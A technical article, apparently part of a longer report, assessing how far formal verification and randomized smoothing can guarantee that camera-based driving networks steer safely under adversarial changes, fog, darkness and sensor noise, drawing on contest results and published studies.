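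In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This 94% overstates its ability, because almost a third of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table shows its results on some networks that are more relevant to driving or that mark the extremes. Where the limit varied between questions, the table gives the average.

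| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
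| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of the smallest networks has become much faster. The original checks of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds for a proof and a third of a second for a counterexample, though one of the harder proofs took 12.9 seconds. Branching contributes a lot to this progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, completed only 54 of the 139 proofs.

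PilotNet's parameter count is well within the range of this table. It has 250,000 parameters, about 1/550 as many as VGG16. KE:SAI's driving policy has 68 million, half as many as VGG16. The learned model planned for NVIDIA's in-car system has about 2 billion, which makes it more than 14 times as large as VGG16, and Alpamayo 2 Super is nearly 250 times as large.

But a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have less than a third of PilotNet's parameters, and their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification easier, but 77 of the 200 verification questions remained unresolved for changes of a single brightness step. Some of the VGG16 questions, by contrast, involved changing only one pixel. Since vision-language-action models are built from far larger transformers, proofs about them seem a long way off.

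The results for the traffic-sign networks are discouraging because these networks are built for driving. They store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and power. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 test cases, even those with the smallest permitted change, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

Steering also requires tighter bounds than most of these benchmarks. A fairly loose bound can be enough for a classifier if the correct label scores far above the others, but a steering network needs a range narrower than the tolerance on every image.

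Each answer also covers only one picture and those close to it. An hour of driving at ten frames a second produces 36,000 pictures. If each check ran to a 100-second limit, checking them all would take 1,000 hours on one machine. The car's camera will later produce pictures that are not in the recording and may not be close to any that are.

Researchers can make proofs easier by adding the calculated bound to the quantity that training minimises, but this usually lowers accuracy. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network trained this way for changes of 2 brightness steps classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and had robustness proofs for 66.0%. For its counterpart trained for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A steering network trained like this might well respond sluggishly to real bends.

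### Whether to trust the tools

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the picture through the network. Users have to trust the proofs from most of these tools, though, and the tools contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen entries in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The contest deducts 150 points for either error and awards 10 for a correct answer. One tool, still under development, received 955 of the 1,135 penalties because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN received one.

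The contest exposed no mistakes by the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It finished within 3% of the winner's score. That is impressive, but a clean record only covers the questions on which somebody can expose a mistake. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The organisers of that benchmark had already removed nearly all the questions for which counterexamples could be found, and they acknowledge that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or up to 77 of its proofs may have been wrong without anyone noticing.

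A subtler problem is that many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a chip that rounds at every step, and different software can round differently. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues put counterexamples that missed the output limit by no more than 0.0001 into a separate category. PilotNet's output on a 500 m bend is 0.002, so a discrepancy of that size would be a twentieth of the command. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to have proofs that a separate program can check, which would be especially valuable to anyone presenting one to a safety assessor.

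### Adding noise on purpose

Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size or design because it needs only the network's outputs. For each picture, the method makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them and steers by the median of the resulting commands, since a few extreme outputs have little effect on the median.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let ε be the Euclidean length of a change to the picture, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. Then, for any change of length ε or less,

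the new median lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the original outputs

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of the original picture overlap with those of the changed picture. Suppose 84.1% of the noisy copies of the original produce a command below 2°. Changing the picture moves the centre of the distribution of noisy copies by at most ε. If ε equals σ, the share of commands below 2° can fall no lower than 50%, so the new median can't exceed 2°. The share falls that far only if the network responds to nothing except movement in exactly the direction of the change.

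With ε = σ = 0.25, the limits are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. If the outputs follow a bell curve, these limits are one standard deviation either side of the centre, so the guaranteed range is narrow only if the network's steering varies little under the noise. This noise is heavy, since 0.25 of the full scale is 64 brightness steps out of 255. In Shen and colleagues' tests, PilotNet performed reasonably well with a standard deviation of 50, though on a lenient score. Training on noisy pictures helps, but the smoothed network will still tend to miss faint detail.

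The protection looks small when the change is spread over the whole picture. If all 39,600 values change equally, a total length of 0.25 allows each one to change by 0.25/199 of the full scale, or about a third of one grey level. With the same total length, an attacker could change 100 values by about 6 grey levels each, or a single value by 64.

Covering a change of one full grey level in every pixel would require an ε of 0.78. With σ still at 0.25, the limits would then be roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles of the noisy outputs, which span nearly the whole spread. For eight grey levels, the budget in the DERAIL attack, the limits would be percentiles too extreme to estimate with any feasible number of samples.

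The percentiles have to be estimated from a limited number of runs. With 1,000 noisy copies, the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles are around the 159th and 841st commands in order of size. For 95% confidence that the range is wide enough, it has to extend to about the 136th and 865th commands. That confidence applies to one picture at a time. With a separate range for each of the 36,000 pictures in an hour's drive, up to 1,800 of those ranges could be expected to be too narrow.

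The guarantee applies to the median, so the car must steer by a median. At ten frames a second and 1,000 copies per frame, PilotNet would have to run 10,000 times a second. Using fewer copies on the road takes less computation, but the car then steers by a rougher estimate of the median that the guarantee covers.

### What the probability refers to

In *Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (*IEEE Access*, 2025), Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues present a framework that tests end-to-end driving networks under image changes too small to notice. They report that it identifies weaknesses and provides probabilistic guarantees on how the networks behave.

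"Probabilistic guarantee" can mean two different things. In smoothing, the range holds for every picture within distance ε, including those an attacker chooses, with a 5% chance that unlucky sampling made the range wrong. The other kind of guarantee limits the share of altered pictures that cause a large error. If none of 1,000 randomly altered pictures causes a large error, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of all such pictures would. NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 contest, offers a method of this second kind because it works better with larger networks and inputs.

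A limit on the share of bad pictures is reasonable evidence about sensor noise, which is random, but much weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker can quickly compute a pattern that random draws would almost never produce.

### Guarantees for a camera and lidar together

Smoothing extends fairly naturally to systems with several sensors. Huang, Chu and colleagues, in *COMMIT*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, did this for networks that detect the vehicle ahead using a camera and lidar. They add noise of one strength to the picture and of another to the lidar points. If an alteration changes the picture by Mₓ and the lidar points by Mₚ, the ratio ε/σ in the formula becomes

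√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)

If each sensor's data changes by one standard deviation of its own noise, the ratio is √2, and the limits widen from the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles to the 7.9th and 92.1st.

Huang and colleagues studied physical alterations, turning the car ahead by up to 30° either way in 62 scenes from CARLA. Such a turn changes far too many pixels for ordinary smoothing, so they divided the 60° range into 600 steps of 0.1°, applied the formula to each step and took the worst result. With 1,000 noisy samples per step, one scene takes 600,000 runs. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the picture changes no more within a step than it does at the ends, which they checked on examples but did not prove.

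The table shows the share of scenes in which each smoothed detector found the car with at least 80% confidence, and the share in which its predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half. "Attacked" is the worst result found in a search over angles, and "guaranteed" is the share of scenes in which the method could rule out failure.

| Detector | Sensors | Found: attacked | Found: guaranteed | Box: attacked | Box: guaranteed |
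|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 80.7% | 75.8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 54.8% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 93.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |

One of the MVX-Net figures must be wrong, because a guaranteed rate can't be higher than the rate under attack. A share of 99.7% is also impossible with 62 scenes.

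Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes detection more robust. The best result in each guaranteed column comes from a combined system, but a different one each time. CLOCs has a lower guaranteed detection rate than the camera alone, and FocalsConv never placed the box well enough at 30°. How the system combines the sensors seems to matter at least as much as having both.

The box columns show that no attack made MVX-Net misplace the box in any scene, but the method couldn't guarantee a good box in any scene either. The true share of scenes in which the box stays good under attack could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. None of these detectors steers a car, so the figures don't carry over to steering angles. However, the median formula was made for numerical outputs and would apply to a steering command without the complications of boxes.

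### Why a ball of pictures is the wrong set

Most of the image guarantees in the contest use a norm ball or a similar box, in which every pixel value can vary independently. In real camera images, pixel values change together. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 contest, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera has moved slightly. To fit the contest format, its designers calculated each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement and let all the pixels vary freely between those limits. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 cases, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. But the movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°, and a counterexample may combine pixel values that never occur together at any camera position.

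The set can instead be defined by its cause. If a single number sets the brightness of the whole picture, the set has one dimension rather than 39,600. Li reports guaranteed accuracy of 70.0% on the ImageNet photo collection for any brightness change within 40%, using a form of smoothing designed for such transformations. The taxiing controller in the contest has a picture generator attached to its input, so four numbers (the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two for the surroundings) determine the whole view. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it, although their results cover only views the generator can produce. Similar reasoning applies to sets built from pictures of the same road in different weather.

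*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) examined an Audi network that outputs the next point for the car to drive to. It trained a small extra network, attached close to the main network's output, to recognise the kind of scene the proof was meant to cover, which avoided having to describe the scene in pixels. The proof depends on the extra network recognising the scene correctly and on an assumption about the values inside the main network.

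Enlarging the ball until it includes bad weather or darkness doesn't work, because the ball then also includes pictures that no camera could record. Suppose at night a lane line drops from a brightness of 200 to 40 and the road surface from 100 to 20. A ball that contains the night picture must let every value change by up to 160. In that ball, the line can have any brightness from 40 to 255, and the road any brightness at all. A network whose steering stayed the same for all these pictures would have to ignore lane lines, so any network that can follow a road will fail this test, however well it steers at night.

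## From a wrong steering angle to a car outside its lane

A proved bound limits how far the steering command can move. Whether the car then stays in its lane depends on its speed, how long the error lasts and how the network steers afterwards. The kinematic bicycle model accounts for speed and duration. It treats the front wheels as one wheel and the rear wheels as another, and assumes that each rolls exactly in the direction it points.

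### Turning degrees into metres

Let L be the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. At speed v, with the front wheels turned by a small angle δ in radians, the car's heading changes at a rate of about vδ/L. Suppose a car is driving along the middle of a straight lane when its steering develops a constant error Δδ. After t seconds the heading is wrong by vΔδt/L, so the car is moving sideways at v times that angle, or v²Δδt/L. Adding up this sideways speed over the duration T of the error gives the drift:

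y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

For example, a car 2.164 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.668 m of room on each side. If its wheelbase is 3.005 m, its speed is 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and the error lasts 1.85 s, the tolerable error is 2Ly/(v²T²) = 4.015/273.5 = 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84°. This is also the tolerance in the weather proofs of the next section. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with the same duration, the tolerable error falls to about 0.075°, because the drift grows with the square of the speed.

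These are front-wheel angles. A steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far, so 0.84° at the front wheels corresponds to roughly 13° at the steering wheel. Comparing a tolerance with a published steering error therefore requires knowing which angle the dataset records.

PilotNet outputs 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius, so the tolerable error does not depend on the wheelbase. That error is about 0.0049 m⁻¹ at 8.94 m/s and 0.00043 m⁻¹ at 30 m/s, while the command for a bend of 500 m radius is 0.002 m⁻¹. At the lower speed, the car could drive straight for 1.85 s in such a bend and still be in its lane. At the higher speed, an error of about a fifth of the command, held for the same time, is enough to take the car out of its lane.

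The formula does not account for the distance the car drifts while recovering. When the car in the example reaches the edge of its lane, it is still moving sideways at 2y/T, or 0.72 m/s, so it will cross the line even if the steering error ends at that moment. An equal and opposite steering angle for another 1.85 s would straighten the car, but it would drift a further 0.668 m. Allowing for this manoeuvre halves the tolerances, to about 0.42° and 0.037°.

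For the same reason, a very short error can matter more than the drift formula suggests. At 30 m/s, a 1° error in a single 0.1 s frame moves the car only 2.6 cm sideways, but it also turns the car by about 1°. If nothing corrects the heading, the car reaches the edge of the lane 1.2 s later.

### Where the formula fails at speed

The formula also assumes a constant speed, a level road without wind and steering that responds at once. At higher speeds the weakest assumption is that the wheels roll exactly where they point. A tyre produces sideways force only if it slips a little, so that it travels at an angle to the direction it points in. For small slip angles, the force is the angle multiplied by the tyre's cornering stiffness, C. Including this in the bicycle model gives, for a long steady turn,

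sideways acceleration = v²Δδ / (L + Kv²), with K = m(ℓᵣ − ℓ_f) / (2CL)

Here m is the car's mass, and ℓ_f and ℓᵣ are the distances from its centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. All four tyres have the same stiffness. Setting K = 0 gives the kinematic model.

Suppose the car weighs 1,800 kg and its centre of gravity is 0.3 m nearer to the front axle than to the rear. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) assumes a cornering stiffness of 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian on asphalt in sunshine and 20,000 to 40,000 in snow. With the midpoint of each range and a speed of 8.94 m/s, the car turns 98% as sharply in sunshine as the kinematic model predicts, and 93% as sharply in snow. At 30 m/s, the figures are 79% and 53%.

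The 0.075° tolerance is therefore stricter than necessary for this car. A car with its weight towards the rear has a negative K and turns more sharply than the kinematic model predicts, so the same tolerance could be too loose. Slippery tyres also weaken the corrections that would bring a car back on course.

The kinematic formula is reasonable for setting a tolerance on small errors, but it can't predict where a car goes after a large one. At 30 m/s, an error of 3° would require a sideways acceleration of 15.7 m/s², about 1.6 times gravity. Ordinary road tyres can't provide that, so the car would slide.

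### How feedback changes the drift

The analysis so far assumes that the network does not react to the drift. In a moving car, the next image shows the lane from slightly off-centre, and the network can steer back.

NVIDIA trained PilotNet to steer the car back to the correct position within two seconds. Moving a car 1 m sideways in that time, by steering one way for the first second and the other way for the next, takes a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², or about 2.2° of front-wheel angle at 8.94 m/s. If a network corrects by 2.2° for every metre the car is off-centre, and also straightens its heading, the car stays in its lane despite a constant steering error of 0.84°. It settles about 0.39 m from the centre, where the correction cancels the error.

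This calculation assumes that the altered image adds a fixed amount to the steering command and doesn't change how strongly the network responds to the car's position. Fog that hides the lane lines could also weaken that response. If the response fell to a quarter of its normal strength, the car would settle 1.56 m from the centre, well beyond the room available.

Feedback can also make steering errors worse, because the view from an off-centre car may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a network makes a mistake on one in 1,000 ordinary frames. A minute of driving at ten frames a second has 600 frames, so the expected number of mistakes is 0.6 if the network recovers from each one. If the first mistake instead leads to views the network can't handle, and it gets every later frame wrong too, the expected number is about 149. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this worst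 case in 2010 and showed that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

Training a network on shifted and rotated views makes the car more likely to recover from a steering error, but only within the range of positions those views cover. A small error that one network corrects can therefore grow under another.

### Why open-loop error is a poor guide

Three networks that are wrong by exactly 1° on every frame have the same mean absolute error in an open-loop test. At 8.94 m/s and ten frames a second, their drift after 1.85 s can still be very different, even without feedback:

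| Direction of the error | Drift after 1.85 s |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.79 m |
| Random in each frame | typically 0.21 m |
| Alternating from frame to frame | 0.04 m |

Only the car whose steering error is always in the same direction leaves the lane. Averaging the error over recorded images discards the order of the errors and can't include how the network responds to its own mistakes.

Felipe Codevilla and colleagues reported in 2018 that two networks with identical prediction errors can drive very differently. This fits Ul Haq and colleagues' finding that many closed-loop violations did not show up in the open-loop results. Open-loop error is also a poor way to rank attacks, since altering more frames in the *AD²* simulations didn't always lower the driving score further.

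### A road patch traced through to the steering

In a driver-assistance system with separate stages, researchers can trace an error from where it enters to the wheels. Liang, Jiao and colleagues did this with openpilot, Comma.ai's open-source system, in *WIP*, a preliminary study for a 2021 security workshop. They connected openpilot to a driving simulator and put a dirty-road patch in the car's path.

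Openpilot's network detects the lane lines, gives each a confidence score, and proposes a path. A planner combines the lines and the path, relying more on the path when confidence in the lines is low. A controller then calculates the steering angle needed to follow the result.

Confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply before the car reached the patch or began to drift. The planner responded as designed by relying on the proposed path, but the patch had bent this path towards the opposite lane. The controller calculated a suitable steering angle for the wrong path. The proposed path failed as a fallback because it came from the same network and image as the lane lines.

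The car drifted more than 1 m, far enough to enter the opposite lane, although the simulation limited how quickly the steering could turn. Once past the patch, it returned to its own lane. It also left the lane when the attacker could change only 30% of the patch's pixels. At 10%, it stayed in the lane but drove less steadily.

The goal of the earlier work on this patch was to push a car 0.735 m sideways, enough to leave a motorway lane, within one second. At 30 m/s, with the wheelbase in the example above, a constant steering error of only 0.28° would move the car that far in that time.

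Liang and colleagues suggest using the drop in confidence as an alarm, because the scores stayed almost stable in normal driving and under ineffective attacks. The idea is sensible, but worn lane markings would probably lower the scores too, and an attacker could search for a patch that keeps them high. The study reports no false-alarm rate. A steering network that outputs only a steering angle has no confidence score to monitor.

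### Why a bound for each image isn't enough

Suppose a verification tool proves that fog never changes a network's command by more than 0.05° on any image in a drive. This is below the 0.075° tolerance for 30 m/s, but that tolerance applies to an error lasting 1.85 s. The proof doesn't rule out a 0.05° error in the same direction in every frame, which by the drift formula would move the car 13 m sideways in ten seconds.

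A proof that the car stays in its lane therefore has to include the network's corrections. One way is to start with a set of possible positions and headings, bound the commands the network could give from any of them, calculate where the car could be a moment later, and then repeat from this new set. The hard part is working out which images the camera could capture from a whole set of positions.

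### A controller that tolerates a wrong prediction

Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using their network only to predict the tyres' cornering stiffness from camera images of the road. A conventional adaptive controller steers and sets a safe speed. The controller needs a range that contains the true stiffness, and randomized smoothing provides one even if someone has altered the image.

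In one version, the network identifies the weather or road surface, and a table converts the answer into a stiffness range. Mistaking sunshine for snow only makes the car slow down, whereas mistaking snow for sunshine makes it drive too fast. The method therefore treats a label as safe if it is correct or too cautious. If pₐ is the probability of the most likely label under the added noise, and p_b that of the most likely unsafe label, the prediction stays safe for any image change up to a Euclidean length of

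(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly, gives 8% a cautious wrong label and gives 2% a dangerous one. If every mistake counted as unsafe, the protected length would be 0.34. Counting only the dangerous mistakes as unsafe raises it to 0.42.

In the other version, the network predicts the stiffness as a number and the median formula gives the range. The range also has to allow for the network's error on unaltered images, which the theorem assumes is at most β. The theorem calculates the range from the unaltered image, which a car under attack doesn't have. A range calculated from the altered image would have to be widened by β at each end to guarantee that it contains the true stiffness.

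The guarantee for this version covers image changes of any chosen size. However, a larger change requires a wider range, and the controller responds by slowing the car, in the extreme case to a stop.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on images from CARLA and two sets of real road images, RTK and RobotCar. Their instability score is zero when the controller keeps the car stable around the lane centre. The table shows the version that predicts labels, with the best of three noise levels in the last column.

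| Images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Instability, attacked | Instability, attacked with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 98.6% | 0% | 200 | 6.4 |
| RTK | 94.2% | 80% | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| RobotCar | 95.6% | 69% | 61.5 | 6.8 |

Some instability remains because the guarantee applies only if the range for the unaltered image is correct and the attack stays within the protected length. The version that predicts a number did better. Attacks raised its instability to 200 on all three collections, and smoothing brought it back to zero. However, its average speed was about 16 to 17 (the paper gives no unit), even without an attack or smoothing, compared with 28 to 29 for the label version.

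RTK may look less vulnerable partly because of the conversion table. The table gives asphalt and cobblestone the same stiffness range, so confusing them has no effect on the car. Its road-surface entries also list dry asphalt at 40,000 to 60,000 newtons per radian, half the range it gives for asphalt in sunshine.

The proof needs no model of the scene, but it assumes that the controller knows the car's position and heading in the lane. A steering network has to get this information from the image, which is what an attacker would alter. The proof also guarantees only that the deviation stays below some constant, which it doesn't compare to the width of a lane. It is a good template for combining a bound on a prediction with a controller that tolerates the remaining error, but it doesn't yet cover end-to-end steering.

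### A camera written as a neural network

For networks that do get their position from the image, one option is to describe the camera mathematically. Other researchers have replaced the camera with trained image generators or approximate models. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) object in *NNLander-VeriF* that testing these substitutes on samples can't guarantee that they match the real camera. They chose a scene simple enough to describe exactly, in which an aircraft approaches a runway that appears in the camera image as two lines.

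They wrote the camera as a ReLU network with weights calculated by hand instead of trained. A pixel lights up if a runway line crosses one of its four edges. Whether two line segments cross depends on whether certain pairs of numbers have the same sign. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and two ReLUs can calculate an absolute value, as in the earlier bound-propagation example.

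Perspective is harder because it involves dividing by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry solved this by describing the aircraft's position with the image coordinates of the ends of the runway lines, which already include the division. Joining the camera network to the controller network then produces a single network from position to command, which ordinary verification tools can check.

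The case study used black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels and a controller with two layers of 128 units. The aircraft flew at a constant 25 m/s and was already lined up with the runway. The controller set only how fast the nose pitched up or down, so the test involved no sideways steering.

They divided the possible views into 4,096 small cubes. They first found how much the command could vary within a cube without the aircraft reaching a specified unsafe state in the next 20 time steps, or two seconds. This took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each limit they tried. A verification tool then checked whether the network stayed within the limit, at an average of 76 seconds per cube, and found it safe. At that rate, checking all the cubes one after another would take about 3.6 days. The paper reports running times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500.

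The proof assumes that the runway lines are the only visible objects, that their dimensions and the camera's are known exactly, and that the image has no noise. The camera network also grows with the image, because it uses 68 units per pixel for each line. That is 17,408 units per line for the image in the case study. For a 200 by 66 image like PilotNet's, it would take nearly 900,000 units to describe just one straight line on an empty road.

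### Covering every view from a region

Computer-graphics scenes allow more complicated surroundings. They consist of coloured triangles, and the position of each triangle's corners determines which pixels it fills. A very small camera movement often leaves every corner in the same pixel. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, uses this fact to define image-invariant regions, which are sets of camera positions that produce identical images.

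Let l be the camera's focal length and p the width of a pixel on its sensor. A corner that is a distance X to the side of the camera and Z in front of it appears in pixel column a if

a ≤ lX / (pZ) < a + 1

A similar condition applies to the rows. The region contains all the positions at which every corner meets its conditions.

Since the image is the same throughout a region, the network's command is too. The researchers' tool, AirVerif, runs the network once for each region, moves the region as the command directs and divides the result into new invariant regions. It continues until every piece has passed a target plane or one has hit an obstacle. AirVerif doesn't need bounds on the network's output, because the network only receives real images from the scene.

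The method's weakness is the number of regions. In later tests, which used a 35 mm lens and images 49 pixels wide, one pixel covers about 15 cm at a distance of 10 m, so a single corner moves to a new pixel every 15 cm. With 1,000 corners at that distance, the image changes about every 0.15 mm. The basic method worked in scenes with around 100 triangles.

In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues use interval images to reduce the number of cases. An interval image stores the lowest and highest colour values that each pixel can take anywhere in a region. Comparing the distances of objects helps keep these ranges narrow. If, from every position in the region, a red triangle fills a pixel at 10 to 10.5 m and a green one is at least 20 m away, only the red one counts towards the pixel's colour range.

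Their tool, CamVerif, gives the interval image to α,β-CROWN, which determines whether the network could output left, straight or right for any image within the ranges. CamVerif then moves the region in each of the directions the network could output. Because the pixels can vary independently, some of these directions may come from images the camera could never produce. If a path hits an obstacle, the tool splits the region into smaller ones to check whether the collision is real.

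The case studies were a drone that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line, both using 49 by 49 pixel images. CamVerif settled 28 cases, finding 21 safe and 7 unsafe, while AirVerif hung on 13 of them. The table shows some of the safe cases and one that CamVerif could not settle.

| Scene | Edges | Distance to target | AirVerif | CamVerif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scene 1 | 36 | 10.5 m | 3 min | 3 min |
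| Simple scene 2 | 39 | 10.5 m | 2 min | 3.2 hours |
| Simple scene 6 | 336 | 10.5 m | 17 min | 12 min |
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | hung | 48 min |
| Warehouse 5 | 50,376 | 10.5 m | hung | 36 hours |
| London street map | 68,400 | 10.5 m | hung | 82 hours |
| Warehouse 5, longer route | 50,376 | 25.5 m | hung | no result in 20 hours |

Handling tens of thousands of edges is a big step forward, but the distances are short. A car at 30 m/s covers 10.5 m in about a third of a second. The starting regions were also tiny, apparently cubes 1 cm wide in most cases. In simple scene 2, the drone was safe from every point in its 1 cm starting cube, but a 3 cm cube contained a starting point that led to a collision.

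For London, CamVerif found no collision even though the interval images never ruled out any of the three directions. The drone would therefore have been safe whichever direction the network output, so the result is weak evidence that the network steers safely. In simple scene 1, the interval images ruled out two of the three directions at every step, so that proof does depend on how the network responds to its input images.

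Both tools assume a motionless scene with an exact 3D model, a perfect camera and a vehicle that can change its velocity instantly. They also assume that the camera always faces the same way. This suits a drone that slides sideways, but a car's camera turns with the car. Turning the car by 1° shifts PilotNet's whole input image by four pixels, while moving it 1 cm sideways shifts an object 10 m away by about a quarter of a pixel. Habeeb and colleagues list camera direction and moving objects as future work.

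Neither tool includes sensor noise. Widening every pixel's range in the interval images by a few brightness steps could cover a limited amount of it. The network could then output more directions from each region, and CamVerif would have more paths to check.

The proofs also apply only to the simulated scene. To support the use of simulation, Habeeb and colleagues cite tests in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. The other 6.7% were not, and a proof about the simulated scene can't rule out such failures.

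## Proofs that cover fog, darkness and low sun

A proof about fog or darkness needs a rule that turns a few numbers, such as the density of the fog, into an image. The perturbation set is every image the rule can produce. Researchers have written these rules as formulas, trained networks to supply them, and built them from pairs of simulated images, but each approach leaves out part of the real condition.

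### Formulas for brightness and haze

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, describe changes in brightness and contrast with

x′ = min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1)

Here x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, b sets the brightness and c the contrast. The min and max keep the result between black and white. Two ReLUs can compute the same result, because min(max(z, 0), 1) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). The formula can therefore be added as a layer in front of the network, so that a verification tool has to handle only two inputs, b and c, instead of thousands of pixels.

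For one classifier of small photographs, the researchers first converted a change in lightness into a separate range for each pixel. With this method, they could prove that the label stayed the same only for changes of up to 0.001 on average, where 1 is the whole range from black to white. An extra layer for lightness raised this limit to 0.047, and dividing the range of lightness into pieces raised it to 0.244. A search found wrong labels at 0.263 on average, so the proven limit could not have been much higher.

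Splitting the range into small pieces matters because bound propagation covers more than the intended images. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a single pass that verifies a network on a set of images also verifies it on every weighted average of them. The average of two rotated copies of a picture is a double exposure, and averages over a wide range of angles can look like a different object. On one network, a single pass covered rotations of only 0.006°, while many small pieces together covered 14.8°. Testing can't replace the proof, since even a million test angles between 0° and 90° leave untested gaps of 0.00009°.

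Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did the same for haze. Their formula is the fog equation with every object at the same distance, so a single number from 0 to 1 sets the amount of haze. They used Marabou to find how much haze two small speed-sign classifiers could withstand. The results often differed from those for a norm ball. On one sign, the first network tolerated a smaller change per pixel than the second (0.002 against 0.006) but more haze (0.62 against 0.53). Two larger networks seemed almost immune to haze on 50 km/h signs, but this was because they classified even a blank, haze-coloured picture as a 50 km/h sign.

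None of these networks steers a car, although the formulas would work just as well in front of a steering network. The formulas' weakness is that they apply the same rule to every pixel. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze needs a more complex model. Darkness needs one too, because when the sun sets in CARLA, the car's headlights come on and brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker. No choice of b and c can reproduce this, because the formula gives equal pixels the same new value even if the headlights reach only one of them.

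### A generator that learns what the camera sees

A trained image generator can include effects that are hard to write down. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained an autoencoder on camera images from a single-lane track in CARLA. Their method, SEVIN, compresses each 80-by-64-pixel greyscale image into eight numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They placed the reconstructing half in front of a steering network, so the verifier α,β-CROWN had eight inputs instead of 5,120.

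They then grouped the codes by steering command, enclosed each group in a simple shape, and checked whether every code inside the shape leads to suitable steering. One check was that images of right-hand bends never produce a command to steer left. On unaltered images, both of their steering networks passed all five checks, each in under a second.

To cover disturbances, they retrained the autoencoder with brightened, darkened or blurred images. With brightness changes of up to 20%, NvidiaNet failed one check, which concerned moderate steering in one direction. ResNet18 passed every check up to 40% but failed two at 50%, including the one about right-hand bends. It also passed every blur test in the results table, although according to the paper's text the heaviest blur caused failures.

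These proofs cover images reconstructed by an autoencoder, but the car steers from original camera images. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers almost identically on both, and they aimed for a difference of about 1%. Autoencoders tend to smooth away fine detail, so the proofs may not cover sensor noise or faint adversarial patterns.

The shapes also leave out many ordinary images. They enclose only sample codes within two standard deviations of the group's average, plus a small margin. That distance would include 95% of a bell curve in one dimension, but only about 14% of codes in eight dimensions if the spread is equal in every direction.

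The paper also doesn't make clear what the checks compare the steering with. The text describes the labels as the simulator autopilot's steering, but the formula for the groups uses the network's own output. If the researchers followed the formula, a pass means that the network steers consistently across similar images, though not necessarily correctly.

### Blending two images from the same position

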